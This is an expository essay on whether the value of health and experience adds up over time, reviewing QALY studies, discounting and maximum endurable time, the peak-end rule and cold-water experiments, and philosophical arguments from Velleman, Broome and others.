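| Condition | Days ill | Days lost, by the sum | Days lost, valuing the whole year | Gap in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute tonsillitis | 7 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.017 |
| Severe gastrointestinal disorder | 10 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 0.033 |
| Migraine, one day a month | 12 | 4.7 | 16.1 | 0.031 |
| Concussion | 14 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 0.017 |
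| Wrist fracture | 122 | 19.4 | 20.4 | 0.003 |
| Severe depression | 183 | 97.5 | 135.4 | 0.104 |

In all six cases, the loss was larger when people valued the whole year, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the wrist fracture. The direction is a little surprising because Tsuchiya and Dolan found that people usually value a health state more highly when it lasts a shorter time.

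The gaps for brief illnesses are small in QALYs but large in proportion. Analysts in England value a QALY at £25,000 to £35,000, so preventing a case of tonsillitis is worth about £105 to £150 by the sum and £525 to £735 by the annual profile. The choice of method could therefore decide whether a treatment costing £300 is good value.

For tonsillitis, the gastrointestinal disorder and migraine, the average respondent gave up more days than the illness lasted. A sum with quality weights between 0 and 1 can't produce that answer, because even a weight of 0, which treats the illness as being as bad as being dead, subtracts only as many days as the illness lasts. Either people consider a day of tonsillitis worse than a day of being dead, which is hard to believe, or they count something beyond the days of illness.

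Imprecise answers could also explain part of the result. The response form first offered rough ranges, and the lowest one above zero was 0 to 14 days. A respondent with no firm opinion who picked the middle of that range would give up a week. Overstating an answer by a week adds 0.019 QALYs to the loss from an annual profile but less than 0.0004 to the loss from the sum, because the researchers scale the answers used in the sum down to seven days of illness. Answers could not go below zero, so careless answers to the annual profiles would tend to exaggerate the loss. A few large answers may also have raised the averages, since 14% of respondents reported at least ten times as much loss under the annual profile as under the sum. The gap for depression is harder to explain this way because it is 38 days.

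Janssen and colleagues conclude that the sum understates the harm and that the annual profile is the better measure. Respondents agreed with one another more about annual profiles than about conditions lasting all year (correlation coefficients of 0.53 and 0.18), and fewer found them hard to imagine (6% against 21%). But everyone had already practiced on annual profiles in an earlier study. Hardly anybody knows what a whole year of tonsillitis would be like, so the answers about the parts may be the unreliable ones. Annual profiles also don't settle whether summing is valid over longer periods, since an analyst who uses them for a ten-year illness still has to add up the years.

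### The first good week and the second

Johnson, Sheehan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Better is Faster?*, ran a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between options and researchers infer the value of each feature from the choices. The 751 respondents, who all reported having major depression, chose between treatments that differed in cost and in how their symptoms changed over six weeks. They never had to value a week on its own, so neither the gap between judging wholes and judging parts nor the bias of the standard gamble could arise.

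A first week of normal mood was worth $147 to them, and a second week added $70. If the second week were worth as much as the first, the two would be worth $294 instead of $217. The interaction is therefore −$77, which is negative, as in the first two-period example.

The respondents also wanted to improve quickly. They valued an improvement that began in week two at $338, compared with $70 for an equivalent one that began in week three. In another comparison, they valued an improvement starting in week three at $147 and one starting in week four at only $29, which was not reliably different from zero. Johnson and colleagues conclude that standard QALY calculations can understate the value of treatments that work fast.

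Ordinary discounting cannot explain this, because at 3.5% a year a week's delay lowers value by less than 0.1%. Healthcare Economist's *More evidence that there are diminishing marginal returns to quality of life* raises the possibility that respondents ignored the word "week" and thought of generic periods. Even if they had thought of years, a 3.5% rate would have reduced $338 only to about $327.

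A time-indexed sum could represent the preference for early good weeks by giving those weeks very high weights, which may be reasonable for people in severe distress. But it could not explain why each additional good week adds less value, as Johnson and colleagues report with the timing held constant. Their model placed about 83% of respondents in a class whose choices gave consistent values for all the sequences, so the dollar amounts may not apply to the rest.

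### The review and the later evidence

Tsuchiya and Dolan reviewed work up to 2002, including five studies, Spencer's coin-toss experiment among them, that tested whether the values people give to separate health states add up to the value they give the whole sequence. Tsuchiya and Dolan concluded that this additivity requirement does not hold. Because the violations followed no clear pattern, they could offer no simple formula for correcting QALYs. But additivity fit group averages better than individual responses, which they found encouraging for economic evaluation.

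The later studies give less reason to rely on group averages. Janssen and colleagues predicted that the sum would understate the harm of brief illnesses, and the averages for all four brief conditions matched that prediction. Johnson and colleagues pooled the choices of a large group and still found that each additional good week added less value. If most people depart from the sum in the same direction, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the error but does not reduce it.

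A simple correction still seems unlikely to work. The loss respondents reported for the whole year was about five times the sum for tonsillitis, two and a half times for concussion and 1.4 times for depression, so no single multiplier would work. Adding a fixed loss for each bout of illness would not work either, because the reported loss exceeded the sum by 12 days for one bout of the gastrointestinal disorder, by 11 days for twelve days of migraine spread over the year, and by only one day for a broken wrist.

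## How duration, peaks and endings change the value of an experience

The simplest health profile is a single state that lasts for a known number of years. Nothing changes, so preferences about the order of events cannot matter. But people often don't value such a profile at a quality weight multiplied by the number of years. How they depart from that formula depends on whether they are looking ahead to those years or back on them.

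### Added years that count for less

When students in Rotterdam chose between lives lasting from 1 to 50 years, a logarithmic curve fitted their choices better than a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of duration adds the same value, so going from 10 years to 20 adds as much as going from 5 to 10.

Other researchers describe the bend with a discount rate. *Immediate Death* (Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. Respondents first chose between two impaired lives of equal length, then between one of those lives and either a shorter life in full health or immediate death. The estimated discount rate was 23%. At that rate, each year counts for about 79% as much as the year before, and the tenth year counts for 12% as much as the first. Ten years of full health are then worth only 4.3 times as much as one. At the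 3.5% rate that NICE uses, the tenth year counts for 73% as much as the first.

Discounting later years also changes the quality weights. Suppose someone considers ten years in an impaired state as good as five years in full health. If all years count equally, the state has a weight of 0.5. At a discount rate of 23%, the first five years hold 76% of the value of all ten, so the weight is 0.76. In Trinidad and Tobago, Pullenayegum and colleagues estimated the value of the worst health state at −1.03 when they assumed all years count equally and −0.54 when they allowed for discounting. They prefer the second figure because it is close to the −0.61 that interviewers had obtained with time trade-offs. This match is weaker support than it seems, because an ordinary time trade-off also treats all years as equally valuable.

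The exact rate deserves little trust. Yu et al. (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to choices by 942 people in Peru and 988 in Denmark, whom they had split into four groups per country. The groups saw different sets of choices, and the third option was immediate death for some and a shorter healthy life for others. The estimated rates were as follows:

| Third option | Peru | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
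| Shorter life in full health | 15% and 25% | 1% and 9% |
| Immediate death | 80% and 117% | 27% and 28% |

At 117%, each year would count less than a third as much as the year before. How much people care about the distant future shouldn't depend on whether a questionnaire mentions immediate death, so these rates must partly reflect how the questions were worded. Still, seven of the eight groups discounted future years by a statistically detectable amount. The exception was the Danish group, at 1%. An Australian experiment, *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*, found rates of 17% when adults imagined themselves in the health states and 15% when they imagined a ten-year-old.

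Interviews suggest that the curve bends partly for reasons other than impatience. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, talked 21 Australian adults through choices like these and found no clear evidence of discounting. Some participants saw little difference between 15 years and 18, while others treated a three-year gap as the same size wherever it fell. A few gave less weight to late years because they would be old by then and probably have other illnesses. They were no longer valuing the health state as described, so their answers would bend the curve even if they cared equally about every year.

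### One curve for every state

If a state has a fixed value and all states share a discount factor, then t years in state q are worth

U(q, t) = V(q) × L(t), where L(t) = 1 + δ + δ² + ... + δ^(t−1).

L(t) is the total weight of the first t years. It can be nonlinear, but it must have the same shape for every health state.

Attema and Brouwer (2012), in *A test of independence of discounting from quality of life*, checked this with a large representative sample of Dutch citizens, using choices without risk. They could not reject a common curve for two states that people generally consider better than death. For a state worse than death, the curve bent more sharply, so later years made less difference relative to earlier ones. One discount factor therefore doesn't fit both kinds of state. A designer could use one curve for good states and another for bad ones, as Attema and Brouwer suggest,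 but three states are too few to show that two curves are enough.

### The point after which more time is unwanted

Some people want to live in poor health for a while but not for long. Health economists use the term "maximum endurable time" for the point after which a person no longer wants more time in that state. No choice of V(q) and δ can produce this preference, because each additional year adds value if V(q) is positive and subtracts value if it is negative. Discounting makes these amounts smaller but never changes their sign.

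Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, looked for such turning points in 90 economics students in Murcia. The students considered seven health states, each lasting 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 years. In one session they ranked the five durations of each state, and in two others they chose between the durations in pairs. Of the 90 students, 43 (48%) had a maximum endurable time for at least one state when they chose, and 64 (71%) did when they ranked. The rates for each state were:

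| Health state | Choices | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate anxiety only | 1% | 10% |
| Extreme anxiety only | 13% | 31% |
| Moderate anxiety, unable to do usual activities | 18% | 40% |
| Extreme anxiety, moderate pain, some trouble with washing and activities | 26% | 47% |
| Extreme pain, moderate anxiety, unable to wash or do usual activities | 43% | 49% |
| Extreme pain, moderate anxiety, confined to bed, unable to wash | 35% | 43% |
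| The worst level of everything | 19% | 15% |

The pattern is strongest for moderately bad states because most people want as much time as possible in a mild state and as little as possible in a terrible one. The duration that students liked best got shorter as states got worse.

If the students had answered carelessly and ranked the five durations at random, most of their rankings would have had other shapes, because only 14 of the 120 possible rankings rise to a peak somewhere in the middle and fall on both sides. Only three of the 90 students ever produced another shape. How often the pattern occurs is less certain. For one health state, a third of the students' pairwise preferences changed between the two tasks, and the pattern became less common when the researchers left out the 57-year option, which twenty-year-olds may find hard to imagine. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues suspect that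 seeing all the durations together makes people think harder about how time and health interact, which would explain why the pattern was more common in rankings.

Similarly, almost half of the participants Peasgood and colleagues interviewed preferred a short time in a very poor state to both immediate death and a longer time in that state. One said they could "soldier on" for a while. The point after which participants no longer wanted more time in the state ranged from three months to two years.

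People can also want a short time in a state for reasons unrelated to the state itself. Many participants wanted a few last weeks to say goodbye, put their affairs in order or pass on computer passwords. Pullenayegum and colleagues' respondents likewise treated immediate death as worse than a life of zero length, by the equivalent of about 0.28 years in full health. Wanting time to prepare for death could explain some of the shorter tipping points in the interviews, but it is a poor explanation for the answers of the students in Murcia, who would have had to accept 13 years in a state they hated to get that time.

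Time trade-offs can hide a maximum endurable time. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues recount experiments in which people preferred the shorter of two periods in poor health but then equated the longer period with more years of full health. The usual explanation is that respondents give up a fixed proportion of whatever duration the interviewer mentions. Someone who always gives up 60% will equate 10 years in poor health with 4 healthy years, and 20 years with 8. Her answers fit a QALY calculation perfectly, even if she would rather have the 10 years than the 20.

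Looking only at the majority in the pooled data also hides the problem with the formula. At most half the students had a maximum endurable time for any given state, and the most common ordering was always either "the longer the better" or "the shorter the better".

### Why constant states cannot refute a time-indexed sum

A maximum endurable time rules out the fixed-reward sum, but it doesn't show that values fail to add up over time. Suppose a woman values one, two, three and four years in a painful state at 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, where a year of full health is worth 1. Her maximum endurable time is two years. Now let the value of the state in each year be whatever that year adds to the total:

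Vt(q) = U(q, t) − U(q, t−1)

The painful state is then worth 0.3 in the first year, 0.1 in the second, −0.1 in the third and −0.2 in the fourth. The running totals are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which match what she said.

The same method works for any state and any curve. The intermediate values cancel, as they do with the history-dependent rewards for agents, so V1(q) to VT(q) add up to U(q, T). These sums can represent the logarithmic curve, the sharper bend for states worse than death and the maximum endurable time. They can also represent the wish to avoid immediate death, because we can add a bonus to the first period of every life that lasts at least one period.

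A time-indexed sum can therefore fit any values people give to constant states, however many states are tested, as long as each combination of state and duration has a single value. Twenty of the students in Murcia violated this condition at least once by making circular choices, preferring one duration to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. No formula for values can fit those choices, whether or not it is additive.

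### Separating the date from the exposure

The woman's third year of pain is worth −0.1. The reason may be the date, for example because she will need to be well enough to work by then, or the exposure, because she will already have endured two years of pain. In a constant state, the date and the exposure advance together, so we can't tell from her answers which one explains the value.

A mixed sequence can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose she can choose between two years in full health followed by death, and two years in full health followed by two years in the painful state. If the value of a painful year depends on its date, the two painful years are worth −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, and she will prefer to die after the two good years. If it depends on how long she has been in pain, the count starts in year three, the two painful years are worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and she will prefer to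 live on.

Only the exposure explanation conflicts with a time-indexed sum. Suppose each good year is worth 1 whatever came before it. Four good years are then worth 4 and four painful years are worth 0.1, for a total of 4.1. Two good years and two painful ones are worth 2.4 in either order, so the two mixed lives total 4.8. In a time-indexed sum, these totals would be equal, as in the earlier two-period example. A sum can still represent her values if the state records how many painful years she has already had.

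The remarks of Peasgood and colleagues' participants sound more like descriptions of exposure, because saying you could bear something for a short period is about how long it lasts, not when it happens. But remarks from 21 interviews can't replace a test with mixed sequences.

Some researchers already use mixed sequences to measure discounting. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y* describes the "direct method", in which a person compares two twenty-year lives. One begins in full health and ends with chronic back pain, and the other begins with back pain and ends in full health. Both lives change at the same moment, which the interviewer shifts until the person is indifferent. If the change comes after T years, then

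L(T) × (1 − U(pain)) = [L(20) − L(T)] × (1 − U(pain)).

The value of back pain cancels, leaving L(T) = ½L(20), so the years before the change carry as much weight as the years after it. Someone who doesn't discount will be indifferent when T is 10. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* starts the same task at T = 10, so a person's first choice shows whether she wants her good years early or late.

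Using this method, Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon found in 2018 that the median French respondent discounted health by 2.2% a year, and that a constant rate fitted better than the hyperbolic alternatives they considered. In the twenty-year task, a rate of 2.2% puts the point of indifference at 8.9 years. The 23% rate from Trinidad and Tobago would put it at 2.9 years, but it is hard to believe that anyone would consider three healthy years followed by seventeen with back pain about as good as three years with back pain followed by seventeen healthy ones.

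The countries and the questions differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to exposure. But we would expect a gap in this direction if people value each additional year in the same state less than the one before, while caring almost equally about different dates. In the depression experiment in the previous section, each additional good week also added less value when the timing stayed the same.

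The direct method can also give wrong results, because its equation assumes that the values of the years add up. Someone who discounts the future but also enjoys getting better may be indifferent at exactly ten years, and the method would then measure no discounting.

### A score for remembered pain

Participants in these experiments judged periods of time they had only read about. Duration affects people's judgments much less when they look back on an episode they lived through.

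*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman. People read a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes during an unpleasant experience such as loud drilling, and judged how bad the episode had been overall. The worst rating and the last one together accounted for 94% of the variation in these judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

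This is the peak-end rule. As a formula, the remembered score is

R = w × (most intense moment) + (1 − w) × (final moment),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Write discomfort as a negative number and let w be ½. Ratings of 2, 5 and 8 then give the first row below, and adding five more minutes at 4 gives the second:

| Discomfort ratings | Peak | End | Remembered score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
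| 2, 5, 8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −15 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | −8 | −4 | −6 | −19 |
| 2, 2, 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −10 |

The extra five minutes worsen the total by 4 but improve the remembered score by 2. Varey and Kahneman's subjects did judge the longer of the first two episodes much less unpleasant.

The last two rows show why no time-indexed sum can reproduce the rule. The same final period improves the score by 2 after a bad episode and worsens it by 2 after a mild one. This violates preferential independence, the weakest of the conditions for adding, because whether the last period is a gain or a loss depends on what came earlier. The peak causes this violation. Date-specific weights could represent a strong effect of the ending if all episodes had the same length, but they can't pick out the peak in advance, because which moment is the peak depends on all the others.

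The rule nevertheless needs very little memory, because keeping track of the most intense moment so far is enough to calculate the score at the end.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose the longer of two painful experiences for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The trials were designed to differ only in those extra 30 seconds, and the researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used in each.

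In each trial the students turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the average fell by 2.65 points. The students, who expected a third trial, then chose which of the two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. In a repetition without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long one.

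The choices of the 11 students who felt little or no relief from the warmer water also fit the rule. For them, the two trials had about the same peak and the same end, and they split almost evenly, with six choosing the short trial and five the long one. Of the 21 who did feel relief, 17 chose the long trial. A student in either group who cared about total discomfort would have chosen the short trial.

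Fifteen students failed to notice that the long trial was longer, and six of them thought it was shorter. But misjudged durations explain little of the students' choices, because the correlation between a student's choice and his judgment of which trial lasted longer was only 0.16. Most students who knew which trial was longer didn't use that knowledge when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues regard choosing the long trial as a mistake, a view the next section discusses.

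Kahneman and colleagues summarize a study of colonoscopies that found similar results for real medical pain. Patients reported their discomfort every minute during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Duration had no significant effect on how bad they later judged the procedure to be, but their discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted those judgments well. Kahneman and colleagues still expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated, and they suspect that the first moments dominate some memories.

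### Peaks compared with averages

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall evaluations. The first moment, the least intense moment and the trend had weaker effects, and the effect of duration was close to zero.

The average of all the moments, however, did about as well as the peak and the end. Adding milder pain can also lower the average, as when a period rated 4 follows ratings of 2, 5 and 8 and brings their average from 5 down to 4.75. So the result is better evidence that people neglect duration than that they judge by the peak and the end. The average is the sum divided by the duration, so it ranks episodes of equal length exactly as the sum does. Only a comparison of episodes of different lengths can distinguish the two.

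The effects of peaks and averages are hard to separate because a person with a very good best day has usually had a good month. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, report that the peak and the average correlated at about 0.8 in earlier work. Several earlier studies also had fewer than 80 participants, and some that controlled for the average found no separate effect of peaks or endings.

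Scharbert and colleagues therefore used four much larger samples, totaling 1,889 people. Four or five times a day for four weeks, participants answered a few questions on their phones or by email about how they felt at that moment, producing 131,575 reports. Afterwards they judged their overall well-being. Peaks and endings influenced these judgments more than they would have if participants had simply averaged their reports.

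The size of the effect depended on whether the final question was about happiness in general or about more specific experiences. The effect was also larger when the peak was defined as the best or worst week and the ending as the last week, rather than as single moments. The rule is therefore milder in everyday life than in the laboratory, since a week is a quarter of the period and a moment is a tiny part of it. Because everyone looked back on about four weeks, the study doesn't test whether people neglect duration.

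### A chocolate bar and a lollipop

The peak-end rule has less support for pleasant experiences. *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) describes an experiment in which people rated a fictitious life that ended on a high note as better than the same life with five more pleasant but less happy years. Other researchers, however, found little or no peak-end effect on memories of vacations and meals.

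Mah and Bernstein followed up a small 2008 study in which children who got a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less satisfied than children who got only the chocolate. They ran three experiments with 988 people, some as young as two. In the largest, people received a Mars bar, a lollipop or both, and rated how happy they were with the gift on a seven-point scale. The Mars bar alone averaged 5.72 and the lollipop alone 4.53. If the peak and the end counted equally, a Mars bar followed by a lollipop should have averaged about 5.1. It averaged 5.76, and the data favored the absence of a peak-end effect over its presence by 12 to 1.

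The results of an experiment with toys were closer to the rule's predictions. Children aged 8 to 15 gave magnetic rocks an average rating of 6.04 and magnetic rocks followed by a plain wooden stick 5.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the average was just as low, at 5.46, when the stick came first, although the rule predicts no drop for that order.

Receiving candy takes a few seconds, and people rated it on the spot without eating it, so they had little to remember and no duration to neglect. These experiments limit where the rule applies but provide little evidence about long or painful episodes. They also don't support adding up the value of each gift. People liked the lollipop well enough when it was the only gift, but adding it to a Mars bar raised the average rating by only 0.04. However, ratings that are already high have limited room to rise on a seven-point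 scale.

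## Whether a departure from the sum is a mistake or a value

Someone whose choices don't fit a sum may be making a mistake, or she may care about something the sum leaves out. An analyst should keep the formula and help her choose better if she is mistaken, but change the formula if she isn't.

### The case for the sum

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue in *Back to Bentham?* that some departures are mistakes. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so he has no preference between them. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the two toasters were equally good for him.

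The theory starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels, with 0 for a neutral moment. It has three main axioms. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total value unchanged. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that is better on its own makes the whole episode better. Given some technical assumptions, a ranking of episodes obeys all three if and only if it follows the integral over time of

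v(u(t)),

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. An integral is a sum over moments instead of years. The function v allows a pain of 8 to count for more than twice as much as a pain of 4.

The case against the cold-water choice doesn't depend on the axiom about replacing parts, which is the controversial one because it requires the value of a part not to depend on what surrounds it. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the 60-second trial doesn't change its value, and making those seconds mildly painful can't improve it. The result is the long trial, so the long trial can't be better than the short one. This argument uses temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain never makes an episode better and adding pleasure never makes it worse. Somebody can therefore reject adding up value over time and still think that the students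 who chose the long trial were wrong.

The peak-end rule breaks the axiom about neutral stretches. Discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8 give a remembered score of −8, and adding five neutral minutes at the end would improve it to −4. Judging by the average also breaks the axiom, since the same five minutes would improve the average from −5 to −3.75.

The axioms cover only episodes that happen for certain. The woman who preferred a guaranteed good period to an all-or-nothing coin toss can satisfy all the axioms, because she always ranks a life with more good periods higher. The theory therefore doesn't imply that her caution is a mistake.

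Kahneman and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where instant utility already includes the effects of whatever came before or lies ahead. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, so the values of activities don't add up even if the values of feelings do. They also apply the theory only where a separate value judgment has made experience the right standard, and they don't think it is the right standard for everything people care about. *Back to Kahneman*, a reply, argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are fully independent of the ones they are combined with.

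### The same pain in a list and in a chart

If people neglected duration because they thought it unimportant, the way an experimenter displays the information shouldn't matter much. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) asked 113 students to judge strangers' discomfort ratings, as in Varey and Kahneman's experiment. One group saw the ratings as a list, another saw a list with ten spaces, and a third saw a bar chart that always had room for ten ratings, so a short episode left most of the chart empty.

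Students who saw the plain list rated episodes of 15, 25 and 35 minutes about equally bad. Those who saw the chart rated longer episodes worse. Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which strategy best described each student's answers:

| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with ten spaces | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
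| Chart with ten spaces | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

Showing people the information clearly may not be enough to make them add. In a second experiment, 13% of students mainly added when the chart stopped at the end of the episode, compared with 33% for the chart with ten spaces. The students seem to have judged how much of the box was shaded. That share is proportional to the sum if the box always has ten spaces, but to the average if the box ends with the episode. Most students in the first experiment said that they had estimated by eye. So neither the adding nor the neglect of duration in this task was a considered view.

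Direct comparisons between episodes are better evidence. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people chose between a long and a short hypothetical episode like those in the cold-water experiment. They almost always chose the short one, although most people who judge such episodes one at a time follow the peak-end rule. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) offers the explanation that people who judge an episode in isolation usually have nothing to compare its duration with.

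### A life that gets better

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of struggle, then leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into disaster and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. His argument only needs this judgment to be reasonable, not universal, because if well-being were additive, the equal sums would leave nothing to discuss.

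A defender of the sum can say that readers don't really accept that the two lives have equal sums, because they may imagine that misery is worse in old age than in childhood. Velleman replies that people asked to explain their preference would be more likely to say that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse.

Velleman doesn't think that timing itself matters. Suppose a politician can have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent. The politician would care if he learned that the later success would complete a long climb and the early one would come before a collapse. How the good years come about also matters. An election victory after decades of effort makes the effort worthwhile, but a lottery win that lets him retire makes it superfluous. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage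 can be the foundation for later happiness in the same marriage, or a waste that ends before a happy second marriage, even if the person feels equally well at every moment in both cases.

If Velleman is right, no formula that uses only the amount and order of momentary well-being can give the value of a life. This rules out even formulas with the interactions described in earlier sections. A multiplicative formula, for example, lets one good year change the value of another, but it still gives the same value to any two lives with the same scores in the same years. To distinguish the election from the lottery, a model has to include what happened and how one event led to another.

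Velleman applies this to decisions about death. A patient may reasonably decline a few more good weeks, or want to live on through hardship, depending on which ending suits her life. In a QALY calculation, by contrast, good weeks always add value. The philosopher Herlitz makes a related objection to using lifetime QALYs to decide which patients are worst off. He argues that this assumes health at one time contributes to a life independently of health at other times.

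Bleichrodt and Filko defend departures from the sum without relying on a theory of a good life. They see no reason in principle why people should satisfy generalized marginality, the condition that characterizes a time-indexed sum. This seems right, because a person can violate this condition without contradicting herself. The woman who wants one guaranteed good period violates it, yet she maximizes expected utility and her preferences are not circular. If they were, an economist could point that out and expect her to want to fix them.

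Consistency doesn't show that an intuition is reliable, however. Trout, in *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence*, discusses Velleman's judgment alongside the peak-end rule and the "James Dean effect", in which people give great weight to how a life ends. Perhaps people prefer the improving life out of the same habit that makes them prefer a painful episode with a milder ending. Velleman's examples partly answer this, because that habit would favor a late lottery win as much as a late election victory, and he expects people to value the election victory more. But he didn't test this expectation in an experiment.

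### Moving the value of a life into its moments

Another response is to keep the sum and change what it adds up. If a success is worth more because of the struggle before it, we can count that extra value in the year of the success. The philosopher John Broome examines this kind of move for a different problem, the value of long lives.

In *The value of living longer*, Broome asks whether times are separable, meaning that we can value the state of a country at each date on its own and then combine those values into an overall one. He compares two populations, each with exactly two people alive at every moment, all equally well off. In one population, people live twice as long as in the other. The two are identical at any given date, so if times were separable, they would be equally good overall. Broome thinks the one with longer lives is better, and concludes that times are not separable.

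One could try to save separability by assigning the value of a long life to individual dates, which Broome calls dispersing it. For example, we could count a person's lifespan as part of her well-being in every year she is alive. Broome tests this with another pair of populations. In one, everybody lives for two years. In the other, at any moment one of the two people alive has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The lifespans of the people alive add up to four years in both cases, so the method ranks the populations equally. But the average life is two years in the first population and only a year and a half in the second. The method fails because it counts a person who lives three years three times as often as a person who lives one.

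The talk *Population, separability, and discounting* considers a proposal, which it attributes to Iwao Hirose, to subtract the value of the years a person loses at the moment she dies. Suppose people can live for up to four years and a good year is worth 10. Somebody who dies after two good years gets 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. Somebody who lives two more years, each worth −2.5, gets 10 + 10 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 15. The method therefore favors the longer life, although its last two years are worse than not living them. This is a mistake because the method counts the loss twice. The person who died early already had a lower total because she missed two years, and the method then subtracted their value again.

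Broome allows a redescription only if we have a reason to believe that the value belongs to the time we assign it to. Without such a reason, we have to know the total value before we can divide it among the times, so we learn nothing new by adding the pieces.

Within a single life, Broome is more sympathetic to adding. Cullity (2005), reviewing *Weighing Lives*, says Broome suggests that completing a project can make the earlier work on it good for a person at the time she was doing it. Cullity applies this to Nelson Mandela, whose life may have been better because he triumphed over imprisonment. To fit that judgment into a sum, we might have to say that prison made him better off while he was there, which is hard to accept. We would also be deriving the value of those years from the value of his whole life, when the sum was supposed to work the other way around.

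Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, avoid this problem by assigning the value to the later date. For them, well-being at a moment consists of what the person enjoys then, what her past adds, and what her expectations add. A scientist who wins a Nobel Prize is better off from then on because of the work that led to it, even if she rarely thinks about the prize. On this account, Mandela's years in prison could remain bad for him and still make his later years more valuable.

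But their definition places almost no limit on which facts about the past can count. They imagine a person who taps one cat on the nose on Monday, two on Tuesday and three on Wednesday. If this sequence makes Wednesday's tapping more valuable, the extra value is part of her well-being on Wednesday.

### When a sum excludes nothing

Such freedom makes it possible to write even the peak-end rule as a sum. Take discomfort ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4, and let the value of each period be the change it makes to the remembered score:

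| Rating | Remembered score so far | Value of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 8 | −8 | −3 |
| 4 | −6 | +2 |

The values add up to −6, the peak-end score, but the last five minutes now have a positive value even though the person found them painful. Additivity was supposed to show what is wrong with the peak-end rule, but after the redescription the rule satisfies it. Adding history to an agent's state allows the same redescription. Velleman makes a similar point about egg rolls. If we define the value of the second one as whatever it adds to the meal, the values are bound to add up.

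Additivity can rule something out only if we can assess a period's value without first knowing the value of the whole. Kahneman and colleagues meet this requirement by relying on what people feel at the time. A person who reports a discomfort of 4 is in pain, whatever came before, so her last five minutes can't be worth +2. But a connection between two periods then counts only if somebody feels it, which leaves out much of what Velleman cares about. Hersch and Weltman can include unfelt connections, but they need a separate theory of well-being to decide which ones matter, and it is that theory that would exclude the cats.

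### How to tell the cases apart

In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) says he knows of few theoretical arguments that could decide between adding up well-being and the alternatives. Some people think a life should improve, others that its ending or its beginning matters most, and others that it should contain a high peak or stay steady. He suggests adding up well-being within a life by default and departing from the sum only for a good reason.

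A preference provides such a reason if the person keeps it after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them over. She should also have it when she looks ahead, since a preference that appears only afterwards may come from the way memory works. And she should be able to explain it in terms she still accepts once she sees what they imply. None of these criteria involves the sum, so they don't settle the question in advance. They are fallible, though, because looking ahead can also mislead people. Kahneman and colleagues cite experiments in which people couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption.

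The preference for the longer cold-water trial does badly on all three. People who compare such episodes side by side in advance almost always choose the shorter one. When researchers draw attention to duration, people agree that it matters. The students also had no reason that would justify the extra pain. In interviews, they gave no sign of wanting to endure more, none described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, and their relief was greater after the short trial. They simply disliked their memory of the longer trial less. Practice may not correct the mistake, since people in a similar experiment with unpleasant sounds still preferred the longer ones after ten choices.

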